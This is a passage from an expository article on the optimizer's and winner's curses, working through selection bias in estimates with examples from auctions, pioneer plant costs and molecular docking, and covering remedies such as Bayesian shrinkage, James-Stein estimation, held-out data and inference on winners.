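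An employer who picks a candidate and then outbids other firms for her can suffer from both the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse. Bazerman and Samuelson describe a similar case in which ten baseball teams pursue one erratic pitcher. Suppose the employer picks the best-looking of eight equally good candidates, and four other firms then bid for that candidate. All the estimation errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2, and firms with higher estimates make higher offers. Choosing from eight candidates would by itself produce an average overestimate of 2.8, and outbidding four rivals for a given candidate would by itself produce one of 2.3.

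Together the two effects produce an overestimate of 3.3. The winning employer's error is larger than seven others of its own and four by its rivals, so it is the largest of twelve. Adding the two separate corrections would give 5.1, which is far too pessimistic. If the candidate's value were specific to each firm, and each firm knew that value exactly, winning would be no reason to think less of her.

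### When "winner's curse" means the optimizer's curse

Researchers in statistics and machine learning often use "winner's curse" when there is no auction. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* uses the term for programs that choose policies by predicted benefit, and cites Smith and Winkler for it. Berman and colleagues treat "winner's curse" and "optimizer's curse" as synonyms, then define two versions. The "selective" winner's curse is disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, and the "global" winner's curse is the amount by which that estimate exceeds the best true value among all the options.

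Geneticists use the term "winner's curse" for another kind of selection, in which they test many genetic variants and report only those that pass a strict threshold. The reported effects tend to be too large, even though several variants can pass at once.

Economists don't fully agree on what "winner's curse" means either. Kagel complains that many theorists use the term for the gap between a bidder's naive estimate and the item's expected value given that the bid wins, even when the bidder allows for this gap and loses nothing. He reserves the term for cases where bidders fail to allow for the gap. Rational bidders therefore never suffer from the winner's curse in his sense, though they face it in the theorists' sense in every common value auction.

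## Why poorly understood options reach the top of the ranking

A novel project can be more likely than a better, familiar one to get a very high estimate. Suppose the familiar project is worth 10, and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 2. The novel project is worth 5, but the analysts know less about it, so the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 6. Both errors are normally distributed with mean zero. The table gives the chance that each estimate exceeds a given threshold.

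| Bar | Familiar project (worth 10) | Novel project (worth 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 12.5 | 11% | 11% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.00003% | 0.6% |

For an option with true value μ and error standard deviation σ, the chance of exceeding a bar b is

P(V > b) = 1 − Φ((b − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. If the bar is above the option's true value, a larger σ raises this chance. If the bar is below the true value, a larger σ lowers it. The two projects are equally likely to exceed a bar of (μ₁σ₂ − μ₂σ₁)/(σ₂ − σ₁), which is 12.5 here. At a bar of 15 the novel project is about eight times as likely to succeed as the familiar one, and at 20 it is more than 20,000 times as likely.

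An option ranks first only if its estimate exceeds the highest estimate among the others, and that threshold rises as the list gets longer. The next table assumes that half of the options on each list are familiar projects, half are novel ones, and the errors in their estimates are independent.

| Number of options | Chance that a novel project ranks first | Average true value of the chosen option |
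|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 8.9 |
| 10 | 45% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 93% | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0 |

Here a longer list leads to a worse choice, whereas it led to a better choice, though also more disappointment, when all the errors were equally large. With 100 options, the executive would do better by choosing at random, which would get her 7.5 on average.

### Five good options and five bad ones

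Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives a more extreme example in *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Five options are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased.

The good options' estimates match those of the five oil companies in the auction example, so the highest again averages 12.3. By the same calculation, the highest estimate among the five bad options averages about 96. Each bad option has a 37% chance of beating 12.3, so the chance that none of the five does is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10%. A bad option therefore ranks first about 90% of the time.

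The winning estimate averages about 99, but the chosen option is worth −17 on average, so the expected disappointment is about 116. On average, the winning estimate exceeds the best true value by 89, and the chosen option falls short of that value by 27, which is the regret. Choosing at random would give −5 on average, so following the estimates is worse than ignoring them. A chooser who knew the sizes of the errors and had a reasonable prior would rank the good options at the top again.

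How often a bad option ranks first depends mainly on the spread of the bad options' estimates and how many bad options there are, and surprisingly little on their true value. If they were worth −$100 each, one of them would still rank first about half the time. A single bad option among the five good ones would rank first 37% of the time, and with ten of each kind, a bad option would rank first 99% of the time.

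### When a very high estimate is a worse sign than a high one

In these examples, a careful executive could find out which estimates are noisy, but often she can't. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, who study management, examined this problem in a 2012 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Its title summarizes the result: "Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability."

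Suppose that true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the options have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 3. True values and errors are normally distributed, and an option's true value is unrelated to the size of its error. An option with an estimate of V is then worth 0.8V on average if the estimate is precise, but only 0.1V if it is noisy. The chooser sees V and has to infer whether the estimate is precise or noisy.

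| Estimate | Chance that the estimate is a noisy one | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 0.60 |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 0.80 |

An option with an estimate of 4 is worth less on average than one with an estimate of 1. Precise estimates almost never reach 4, so an estimate that high is mainly a sign of noise. An estimate must reach nearly 8 to be as good a sign as a 2. By contrast, when all errors are normally distributed with the same spread, a higher estimate is always a better sign.

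Raising the cutoff for selection can therefore make the accepted options worse on average. If the chooser accepts every option with an estimate above 0, the accepted options are worth 0.48 on average. Raising the cutoff to 1 increases this to 0.64, but raising it to 3 lowers it to 0.52. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows a similar reversal over time. In their model, performance in each period is skill plus noise, and the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

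### Other reasons why unfamiliar options rank first

Unfamiliar options would often rank first even if their errors were no larger, because there are usually more of them. A firm that has built only a few kinds of plant can imagine many more. If untried designs outnumber tried ones by ten to one, and all are equally good and equally well measured, an untried design ranks first ten times out of eleven.

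The ratio is far more lopsided in drug chemistry. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports that chemists could choose from about 3.5 million in-stock molecules in 2016. Suppliers have since added molecules that nobody has made yet but that they can make to order, bringing the total to over 29 billion.

Experience also corrects the estimates of familiar options. Suppose two projects are each worth 10, but a firm's analysts initially estimate both at 14. The firm runs one of them three times and earns 9, 11 and 10, so the analysts lower that estimate to about 10. The untried project is still estimated at 14 and now ranks first. Firms seldom correct underestimates this way, because they rarely try projects that look bad.

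A further cause is extrapolation. Analysts often estimate a new option with a model fitted to old ones, such as a straight line that relates the size of a plant to its profit. If the line comes from n plants whose sizes have a standard deviation s, and the noise in the profits has a standard deviation σ, then the standard error of the line at a distance d from the average size is

(σ/√n) × √(1 + (d/s)²)

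With 25 plants, this is 0.2σ at the average size, 0.63σ at three standard deviations from it, and 2.0σ at ten. These figures assume that the relationship is a straight line. If it curves, the error can grow much faster. A search for the highest prediction also leads to the region where the model is least reliable, because the highest point of a sloping line is always at one end of the range.

### Plants that cost twice their estimate

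Large estimation errors are well documented for industrial plants that use new technology. When options are compared on cost, a project looks too good if its cost is underestimated. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND study for the US Department of Energy, analyzed 44 plants that private firms had built in North America. Most were the first of their kind. For 40 of the plants, the researchers compared 106 cost estimates with the final costs, after removing the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in what the plant was supposed to produce.

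| Estimate | Range that planners expected, as a share of actual cost | Average estimate, as a share of actual cost | One standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% |
| Second | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% |
| Preliminary, after project definition | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% |
| Budget, during engineering | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% |
| Definitive, with engineering nearly complete | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% |

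Most of the variation in the errors depended on how new the technology was, how thoroughly the firm had defined the project, and how complex the plant was. Bad luck and other outside causes explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall before the researchers removed their effects. More than half of the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up.

Merrow and his colleagues attribute the low estimates to what the engineers didn't yet know. As a project advances, engineers discover problems, and solving them almost always adds to the cost. The plant may need a unit to remove impurities, for example, or a more expensive alloy that resists corrosion. On this account, early estimates for pioneer plants are biased low whether or not the firm goes on to build.

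In *Sample Selection and Cost Underestimation Bias in Pioneer Projects*, Quirk and Terasawa (1986) argue that unbiased estimates would produce the same pattern. Firms use cost estimates to decide which projects to reject or abandon, so a disproportionate share of the projects they complete had estimates that were too low. Under certain mathematical conditions, the apparent bias is larger for riskier projects.

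The less precise its estimates, the more a firm tends to underestimate the cost of the projects it chooses. Suppose every project would really cost $100 million, the estimates are unbiased with normal errors, and a firm builds only the projects with estimates below $100 million. If the errors have a standard deviation of $5 million, as they might for a standard plant, the average estimate for the projects it builds is $96 million. If the standard deviation is $40 million, the average is $68 million.

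The RAND data can't separate the two explanations, because the sample contains only finished plants and doesn't show what the abandoned projects would have cost. Both explanations probably contribute, since the engineers' accounts of late discoveries are specific and the firms certainly screened projects by estimated cost. *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1986), the working-paper version of Quirk and Terasawa's article, also argues that "bottoms up" estimation, the most accurate method, produces estimates that are too low even without selection, because it leaves out the value of information.

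Large errors also occur outside chemical plants. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) describes cost overruns, benefit shortfalls and underestimated risks in large infrastructure projects.

### Billions of molecules, ranked by a flawed score

Drug researchers now use a method called docking to rank very large numbers of molecules. A program fits a model of each molecule into a model of a protein and scores how well the two should bind. Chemists then make and test a few dozen or a few hundred of the molecules that score well.

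Lyu and his colleagues docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against three proteins and found that the very best scores often belonged to artifacts, molecules that score well only because of a flaw in the scoring method. Against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 molecules out of 1.3 billion had the wrong tautomer, meaning the program had put hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Beyond the top 100,000, these artifacts almost disappeared.

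The number of artifacts grows in proportion to the size of the library. Genuine scores improve much more slowly, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact. A library of a million molecules then contains 10 artifacts, which can fill at most a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill the top 100 many times over.

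Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artifacts from ordinary scoring errors, which affect most molecules and are spread more evenly through the ranking. Artifacts are so rare that the usual control tests, run on small sets of molecules before a large screen, tend to miss them. They also differ between proteins, so fixing one flaw in the score doesn't prevent artifacts in the next screen. Against the dopamine D4 receptor, for example, the main artifacts were molecules bent into strained shapes.

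One remedy is to test options from further down the list as well as the top. In a simulation, Lyu and his colleagues took 20 molecules from each of five ranges, from the top 100 down to the top million. For the larger libraries, this reduced the share of artifacts among the 100 selected molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

Another remedy is to score the leading molecules again with a method that has different flaws. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. The researchers chose 128 molecules with very high docking scores, and a second scoring method flagged 39 as probable artifacts. When the researchers made and tested all 128, none of the 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 57% of the other 89 did.

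The first score had ranked both groups near the top, so it could not have told them apart. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) reports that the study also applied the second method to nine other screening campaigns, where it flagged between 7% and 19% of the leading molecules. In three of those campaigns, it also wrongly flagged one potent molecule. A slower, more detailed calculation caught 37 of the 39 AmpC artifacts without flagging any molecule that worked. A third method caught at most 24 of the artifacts and wrongly flagged nine molecules that worked.

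Larger libraries have still led to better discoveries. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two screens against AmpC, one of 1.7 billion molecules and an earlier one of 99 million. The larger screen had twice the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that work), and its hit rate rose steadily with the docking score. The comparison is uneven because the researchers tested 1,521 molecules from the larger screen but only 44 from the smaller one.

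Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) screened up to 13.2 billion molecules and made a more even comparison in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*. Among 187 high-ranking molecules from each screen, they found 27 reasonably strong inhibitors from the library of 13.2 billion and 11 from the library of 1.7 billion. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports stronger molecules from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of 7 million, though its researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller one.

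The top 100 could be full of artifacts despite these results, because the chemists didn't simply take the top 100. For AmpC they considered only negatively charged molecules, which the enzyme is known to bind preferentially, and they inspected the candidates before ordering them. In Mailhot and colleagues' experience, artifacts start to appear within the top one in a million, while the hit rate peaks at around the top one in 100,000. In a library of 13.2 billion, the top one in a million is about 13,000 molecules, far more than any laboratory would test, so a chemist who trusted the ranking could spend her whole budget on molecules from that group.

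Their data also offer a hint that molecules from large families of similar candidates are more promising. Their search program finds new candidates by looking for molecules similar to those that already scored well, so it reaches members of large families early. Among the strongest inhibitors, hit rates were higher for the molecules it found early, which the researchers take as support for this idea.

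### When uncertain options don't rise to the top

Large errors help an option that must look exceptional to be chosen, but they hurt a good option that only has to clear a low bar. Suppose a bank approves every loan with an estimated value above 5, and two loans are both worth 10. If the errors in their estimates have standard deviations of 2 and 10, the first loan passes 99% of the time and the second only 69%.

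Evaluators can also penalize options they don't understand. Rasmusen lists reasons managers might lean against new projects, including cautious rules of thumb and a wish to offset padded proposals. But a mild penalty may not be enough. If Yudkowsky's chooser subtracted one standard deviation of error from every estimate, a bad option would still rank first 40% of the time. Subtracting two would reduce this to under 6%.

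An analyst who counts only the benefits she can document will tend to underestimate an unfamiliar project, and a large enough downward bias can outweigh the effect of the wider spread of errors. The effect also disappears if analysts respond to ignorance by writing down a standard figure, because ignorance moves options to the top only when it makes their estimates vary more. If analysts know nothing about twenty projects and give each one the average value of past projects, they may be badly wrong about every project, but none gets an extreme estimate.

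Like equal errors, shared noise and large real differences between the options make a search safer, as Arbital notes. If one of Yudkowsky's good options were worth $1,000, the five bad ones would almost never rank above it.

### What an uncertain option can teach

Sometimes choosing an uncertain option is sensible even though it is probably worse. Suppose a firm has a familiar product that earns 10 a year. A new product has a 20% chance of earning 30 a year and an 80% chance of losing 10 a year, so on average it loses 2 a year. After one year, the firm learns whether the new product earns or loses money and can switch back at no cost.

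If the firm will sell a product for only one year, it should choose the familiar one. Over ten years, the familiar product earns 100. If the firm tries the new product first, it earns −2 on average in the first year. It then keeps the new product if it succeeded and otherwise switches to the familiar one, earning an average of 14 a year and bringing the ten-year total to 124. Trying the new product first is worthwhile whenever the firm has more than four years ahead of it.

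Computer scientists study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Many bandit algorithms deliberately favor uncertain options. A well-known rule called UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1, gives each option a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus of

√(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds played and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option. After 1,000 rounds, an option with 500 trials gets a bonus of 0.17, and one with only 10 trials gets 1.18. If the option turns out to be poor, further trials reduce both its average and its bonus, and the algorithm moves on.

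Yudkowsky's ten options are much less dangerous if the chooser faces them for 100 rounds and learns an option's true value after trying it once. She tries each bad option at most once, and each time she loses 30 compared with choosing a good one. She loses about 57 in total on average, and never more than 150. If she had to keep her first choice for all 100 rounds, she would lose about 2,700 on average.

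Drug screening resembles the first case. When a high-scoring molecule turns out to be an artifact, the chemists lose the cost of making and testing it, but they learn something about the flaws in their score. A pioneer plant can be similarly useful to a company that intends to build more plants with the same technology. Merrow and colleagues note that an innovative plant may perform poorly and still pay off handsomely if the later plants do well.

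A single irreversible choice offers no such return. If the firm in the example had to commit to one product for ten years, the new one would average −20 and the familiar one would still earn 100. The firm would learn the new product's true value just as quickly but could not act on it. Bandit algorithms also depend on being able to continue after a failure. If a failed product would bankrupt the firm in its first year, the firm would never reach the nine better years that justified the trial.

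Estimation errors are also a poor substitute for a deliberate bonus for information. A chooser who values information can base the bonus on how many decisions remain and reduce it to zero for the last one. Estimation errors are just as large in the last round as in the first, and they favor whichever uncertain option happens to be most overestimated, which may not be the one she would learn the most from.

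A firm facing an irreversible choice can try to learn more before it commits, for instance by building a small pilot plant. The RAND researchers found no relationship between pilot plants and either the accuracy of cost estimates or later performance, though missing data limited that analysis. They also found that firms normally commit to building earlier than it seems, when they approve a full design, because the design alone can cost 10% or more of the total. Firms made that decision using the preliminary estimate, which averaged 78% of what the plant would cost.

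## Correcting estimates with a prior

An executive who can't learn more before she commits can still correct the estimates she has. Smith and Winkler recommend combining them with a prior, which is the probability distribution she assigned to the true values before seeing any estimates. In the simplest case, the corrected figure lies between the estimate and the prior mean, and closer to the prior mean when the estimate is noisier. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

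### The shrinkage formula

Suppose that the executive's prior for an option's true value μ is a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). The estimate V is the true value plus a normal error with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given the estimate is proportional to the prior density of μ times the density of V given μ:

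exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²)

The combined exponent is quadratic in μ, so the result is another normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ²

Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate, or posterior mean:

m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here m is what the executive would expect the option to be worth if she had no estimate, and V − m is how much better the estimate makes it look. The weight w is the share of this apparent advantage that she should believe. It equals the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between options.

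| Standard deviation of the error | Weight w | Corrected value of an estimate 10 above the prior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Half the prior's | 0.8 | 8 above |
| Equal to the prior's | 0.5 | 5 above |
| Twice the prior's | 0.2 | 2 above |
| Three times the prior's | 0.1 | 1 above |

The doctor in the earlier example used this formula implicitly. With w = 0.69 and a group average of 130, a blood pressure reading of 160 became 151.

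### The ten options again

The formula makes a large difference in Yudkowsky's example, which has ten options. Five are worth $10 each and have fairly precise estimates, and the other five are worth −$20 each and have very noisy estimates. A chooser who relied on the raw estimates usually took a bad option.

Suppose she knows how noisy each estimate is but not which options are good. She gives every option the same prior, with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, which happen to be those of the ten true values.

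| | Good options | Bad options |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance σ² | 4 | 10,000 |
| Weight w = 225/(225 + σ²) | 0.983 | 0.022 |
| Highest raw estimate, on average | 12.3 | 96 |
| The same estimate after correction | 12.0 | −2.8 |

The good options now rank at the top. A bad option would need a raw estimate of about 770, nearly eight standard deviations above its true value, to outrank an option with a corrected estimate of 12. Expected regret falls from 27 to almost zero, and expected disappointment falls from 116 to 2.

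The correction can reverse the ranking here because the two groups have very different weights. If all the options had the same prior and equally noisy estimates, they would all have the same weight, and the correction would change the estimates without changing the ranking.

Shrinkage lowers noisy estimates at the top of the list, as a penalty for uncertainty would, but it also raises estimates below the prior mean. Suppose one option has a precise estimate of −15 and another has a very noisy estimate of −60. The corrected figures are −14.8 and −6.2, so the chooser should prefer the second option. She has good evidence that the first is worse than average and hardly any evidence about the second. Subtracting one or two standard deviations of error from every estimate would instead lead her to choose the first option.

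### Why the correction removes expected disappointment

The proof doesn't require normal distributions. Let V now be the whole list of estimates, and let M_i, the corrected estimate of option i, be the average of μ_i given V. The executive chooses the option c with the highest corrected estimate.

1. Once she has the estimates, c is fixed, because her rule for choosing uses only V.
2. Given V, every option i is worth M_i on average, so the chosen option is worth M_c on average.
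3. Averaging over all the lists of estimates that she might have received gives

E[μ_c − M_c] = 0

With 100 options whose true values vary as much as the errors do (σ = τ = 1), the highest raw estimate is on average 3.55 above the value of a typical option. The corrected estimate is on average 1.77 above it, and so is the chosen option's true value.

Nothing in the proof depends on choosing the highest number. An executive who always took the third-best option on the list would also get what she expected on average. But choosing the highest corrected estimate gives the best results. If j is the option that some other rule would pick from the same estimates, then

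E[μ_c] − E[μ_j] = E[M_c − M_j] ≥ 0

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* uses this argument to show that ranking options by corrected estimates is at least as good as ranking them by raw ones. Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address this comparison.

The same post raises a puzzle. If the prior is extremely wide, w is close to 1 and the corrected estimates are almost identical to the raw ones, yet only the corrected ones are supposed to be free of disappointment. The explanation is that the proof assumes true values vary as widely as the prior implies. Among options that differ so much, the highest estimate nearly always belongs to the best option, so the raw estimates cause hardly any disappointment either.

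The proof therefore applies only to an average over true values drawn from the prior and errors drawn from the assumed error distribution. If the executive has the wrong prior or the wrong error variances, the guarantee no longer holds. Even with the right ones, the winner's corrected estimate can be too high or too low on average for a particular set of true values. For the ten options, it averages $12, while the winner is worth $10. If one of the good options were worth $40 instead, the executive would pick it and underestimate it by about $0.80 on average. Over many sets of options drawn from the prior, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

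By contrast, the theorem that the highest raw estimate tends to be too high holds for every fixed set of true values. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee frequentist because it concerns how often a method errs over repeated samples while the true values stay the same.

### Dawid's argument about selection

If the priors and errors for different options are independent, the corrected estimate for a project is the same whether the executive named that project in advance or picked it because it ranked first out of a hundred. Many statisticians find this consequence of the proof odd.

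A Bayesian's conclusions already take all the data into account, and choosing which conclusions to look at doesn't change the data. The British statistician Philip Dawid therefore wrote, in a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes, that "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in García Rasines, *Selective Inference*).

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates the point with a laboratory that tests ten drugs at a time. The true effects have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 4, so the weight should be 1/5. Senn ran 1,000 simulated experiments. He picked a drug at random in half of them and the drug with the highest estimate in the other half.

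The selected drugs had higher estimates and higher true effects than the random ones. But the slope of true effect against estimate was 0.20 for the selected drugs and 0.19 for the random ones. Drugs with the same estimate had about the same true effect on average, whether they were selected or picked at random.

He explains that anyone who can write down the prior already knows how the effects of all such drugs are distributed. The formula in effect compares each drug with that whole population, so nine more drugs from it add no information.

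Dawid's argument requires the analyst to use everything she knows, including how she got the data. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, argues that an adjustment is necessary if the prior is non-informative or if the true value is a fixed constant. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, give two examples from online experiments, in which a company shows a new version of a product to a random group of users. The ordinary correction is enough if the company tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, but not if it tests one change many times and analyzes only the successful tests.

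In the second case the error can be large. Suppose the change is worthless, each test has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst receives only the tests with an estimate above 1.645. Those estimates average 2.06. If she receives five of them, treats them as the only tests, and applies a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, she will conclude that the change is worth about 1.7. Receiving more of these tests would make her conclusion worse, because she would trust their average more. To fix this, she has to account in her model for never seeing the tests that fall below the cutoff.

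### Where a prior can come from

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* agreed that the problem was real but was unhappy with the solution, because it wasn't obvious which prior to use.

The simplest source for the prior is a record of past options. The variance of the estimates is τ² + σ². If a firm's past estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and their errors have a standard deviation of 4, then τ² = 25 − 16 = 9, and w = 9/25 = 0.36. The record should include the proposals that the firm rejected, because the approved ones are not a representative sample of all proposals.

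#### Learning from the other options

If there is no such record, the current options can supply some of the information. In a hierarchical model, some features of the prior, such as its mean, are unknown, and the analyst learns about them from all the estimates together. Smith and Winkler used models of this kind, as did Rogard's group.

Senn shows how this changes the correction for the leading drug. He supposes that the drugs being tested are chemically related, so that they share a class average, which is itself uncertain. The prior for any single drug still has mean 0 and variance 1, but part of that variance now lies between classes and part lies within them. The leading drug has an estimate of 3, the others average 1, and the error variance is 0.5. Without the class structure, the corrected estimate would be 2 however many drugs there were. With it, Senn's formula gives these figures:

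| Share of the variance within a class | 2 drugs tested | 5 drugs tested | 100 drugs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |

If related drugs hardly differ, a long list of mediocre ones is strong evidence that the leader was lucky. If they differ a lot, the other drugs' average of 1 mainly shows that the class is better than expected, which slightly raises the leader's corrected estimate. Senn found it disturbing that the answer depends so much on how much related drugs differ, since this has no effect when there is only one drug.

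*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reports that several statisticians later traced Dawid's paradox to priors that treat the true values as independent. Independence does explain the strangest part of the paradox, that the number of rivals and their results don't matter. But the proof doesn't assume independence. In Senn's hierarchical model, an analyst who uses all the estimates still needs no extra adjustment for having picked the leading drug, but she can no longer ignore the other drugs.

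#### Empirical Bayes

A quicker approach, called empirical Bayes, estimates the prior from the options and then applies the shrinkage formula as if that prior were known. Another commenter on the LessWrong post gave an example that suits this method. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with a number. The first label, 50, is the exact count. Each of the other nine labels is the true count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. They are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

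The nine numbers average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes. The weight is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the corrected value of the 60 is 49.4. This is less than 50, so the chooser should take the box marked 50. That is the right choice, because the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the other nine.

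She has only just avoided the wrong box, though, and another reasonable formula would have led her to it. Charles Stein and Willard James published that formula around 1960. For p estimates whose errors have a variance of 1, it replaces each estimate x_i with

(1 − (p − 2)/|x|²) x_i

where |x|² is the sum of the squared estimates. Berger (2025) recounts the history in a set of conference slides. With one or two options, no method has a lower expected squared error than the raw estimates for every possible set of true values. With three or more, the James–Stein formula does, when the errors are added up over all the options. If there are ten options and all are worth zero, the expected total squared error falls from 10 to 2.

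This is a frequentist guarantee, so it needs no prior, but the formula is closely related to the Bayesian one. If the true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², then the average of (p − 2)/|x|² is exactly 1/(τ² + 1), which is 1 − w.

A version that shrinks toward the average of the estimates uses p − 3 instead of p − 2. For the nine boxes, it gives a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.07, and the 60 becomes 52, above the exact 50. Nine noisy estimates are too few to determine how much the boxes really differ. The James–Stein guarantee also covers only the total error over all the options, so the estimate for the top-ranked option, which is the one the chooser cares about, may not improve.

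With thousands of options, an analyst doesn't even have to assume that the prior is normal. Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford, showed in a 2011 paper how to correct for selection bias with an older result known as Tweedie's formula. Let f(V) be the density of estimates at V, and suppose that all the errors are normal with variance σ². The slope of a normal density centered on μ is −(V − μ)/σ² times its height. Averaging over the true values that could have produced V gives f′(V) = −(V − E[μ | V]) f(V)/σ², and therefore

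E[μ | V] = V + σ² f′(V)/f(V)

The formula no longer contains the prior. It uses the distribution of the estimates instead, which the analyst can observe. Where estimates become rarer as V rises, errors have raised more of the estimates at V than they have lowered, so the correction is downward. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 3 and the density of estimates near 14 falls at a rate of 10% per unit, an estimate of 14 is corrected to 14 − 9 × 0.1 = 13.1.

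The analyst needs the slope of the distribution at the winning estimate, but that slope is hard to measure because estimates are sparsest there.

### Corrections that need no prior

The simplest alternative to a prior is to collect two independent estimates of every option, use the first set to choose, and report the chosen option's second estimate. Only errors in the first set can affect the choice, and they are unrelated to errors in the second, so the reported estimate is unbiased whatever the true values are. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the proof.

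Analysts usually create the two estimates by splitting one data set. In machine learning, the second part is called held-out data. The guarantee fails if anyone changes the choice after seeing the held-out scores. It also requires a sound evaluation method, since a misspecified model can make the same mistake on both parts.

Berman and colleagues give a formula for how much splitting the data worsens the choice between two treatments. Suppose each treatment has 50 participants, and the better treatment's advantage is 0.2 standard deviations of the individual outcomes. An experimenter who chooses using all the data will pick the worse treatment 16% of the time, compared with 24% for one who uses only half.

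Unlike shrinkage, a second estimate does not by itself make noisy options less likely to be chosen. If Yudkowsky's chooser picks by the first set of raw estimates, she still usually takes a bad option. A second estimate of that option averages −$20, but its error also has a standard deviation of $100, so 38% of the time it will be higher than the $10 that a good option is worth.

#### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

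Rogard, Gelman and Lu's second remedy was the parametric bootstrap. The analyst treats the estimates as the true values, adds new random errors to them, and measures how much the option that now looks best is overestimated. She repeats this many times and subtracts the average overestimate from the highest original estimate.

The bootstrap tends to correct too little when the options are similar, because the estimates differ more than the true values do. For two equally good options whose estimates have errors with standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 0.56. The bootstrap removes 0.40 of that 0.56 on average.

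For options that vary continuously, an analyst can sometimes calculate the bias. In the least-squares example, a curve's average squared error is 2σ²d/n higher on new data than on the data used to fit it, so anyone who knows the noise variance can add this amount to the score without holding out any data. This idea goes back to the Akaike information criterion of 1974, and Iyengar and colleagues extend it from fitted models to decisions.

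In the test with 40 assets, the investor also had to decide how cautious the program should be. Scores on the original data understated the portfolios' risk. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, overstated it because each portfolio was built from a smaller sample. The calculated correction was accurate enough to identify the best level of caution, but unlike cross-validation, it requires formulas for the costs and for how the program computes its decision.

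#### Inference on winners

"Inference on Winners", a 2024 paper by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, presents another approach, based on the fact that the winning estimate had to exceed the runner-up's. If the runner-up's estimate is 13, the winner's estimate comes from a normal distribution with everything below 13 cut off. The corrected estimate is whatever true value would make the winner's observed estimate the median of this truncated distribution. It is too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true values are.

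Suppose the winner has an estimate of 14, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3. The corrected figure depends heavily on how close the contest was:

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 13.6 |
| 13 | 8.5 |
| 13.9 | −48 |

The last figure is absurd as a forecast. When two estimates are nearly tied, the winner's small lead is very weak evidence of its true value, and the method produces extreme corrections and enormous confidence intervals. The three economists therefore also propose a hybrid that limits the corrected figure to a wide range around the raw estimate. With the settings that Berman and colleagues used for two options, the corrected figure can't fall more than about three standard deviations below the estimate, which here means about 5.

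### Tests on experiments

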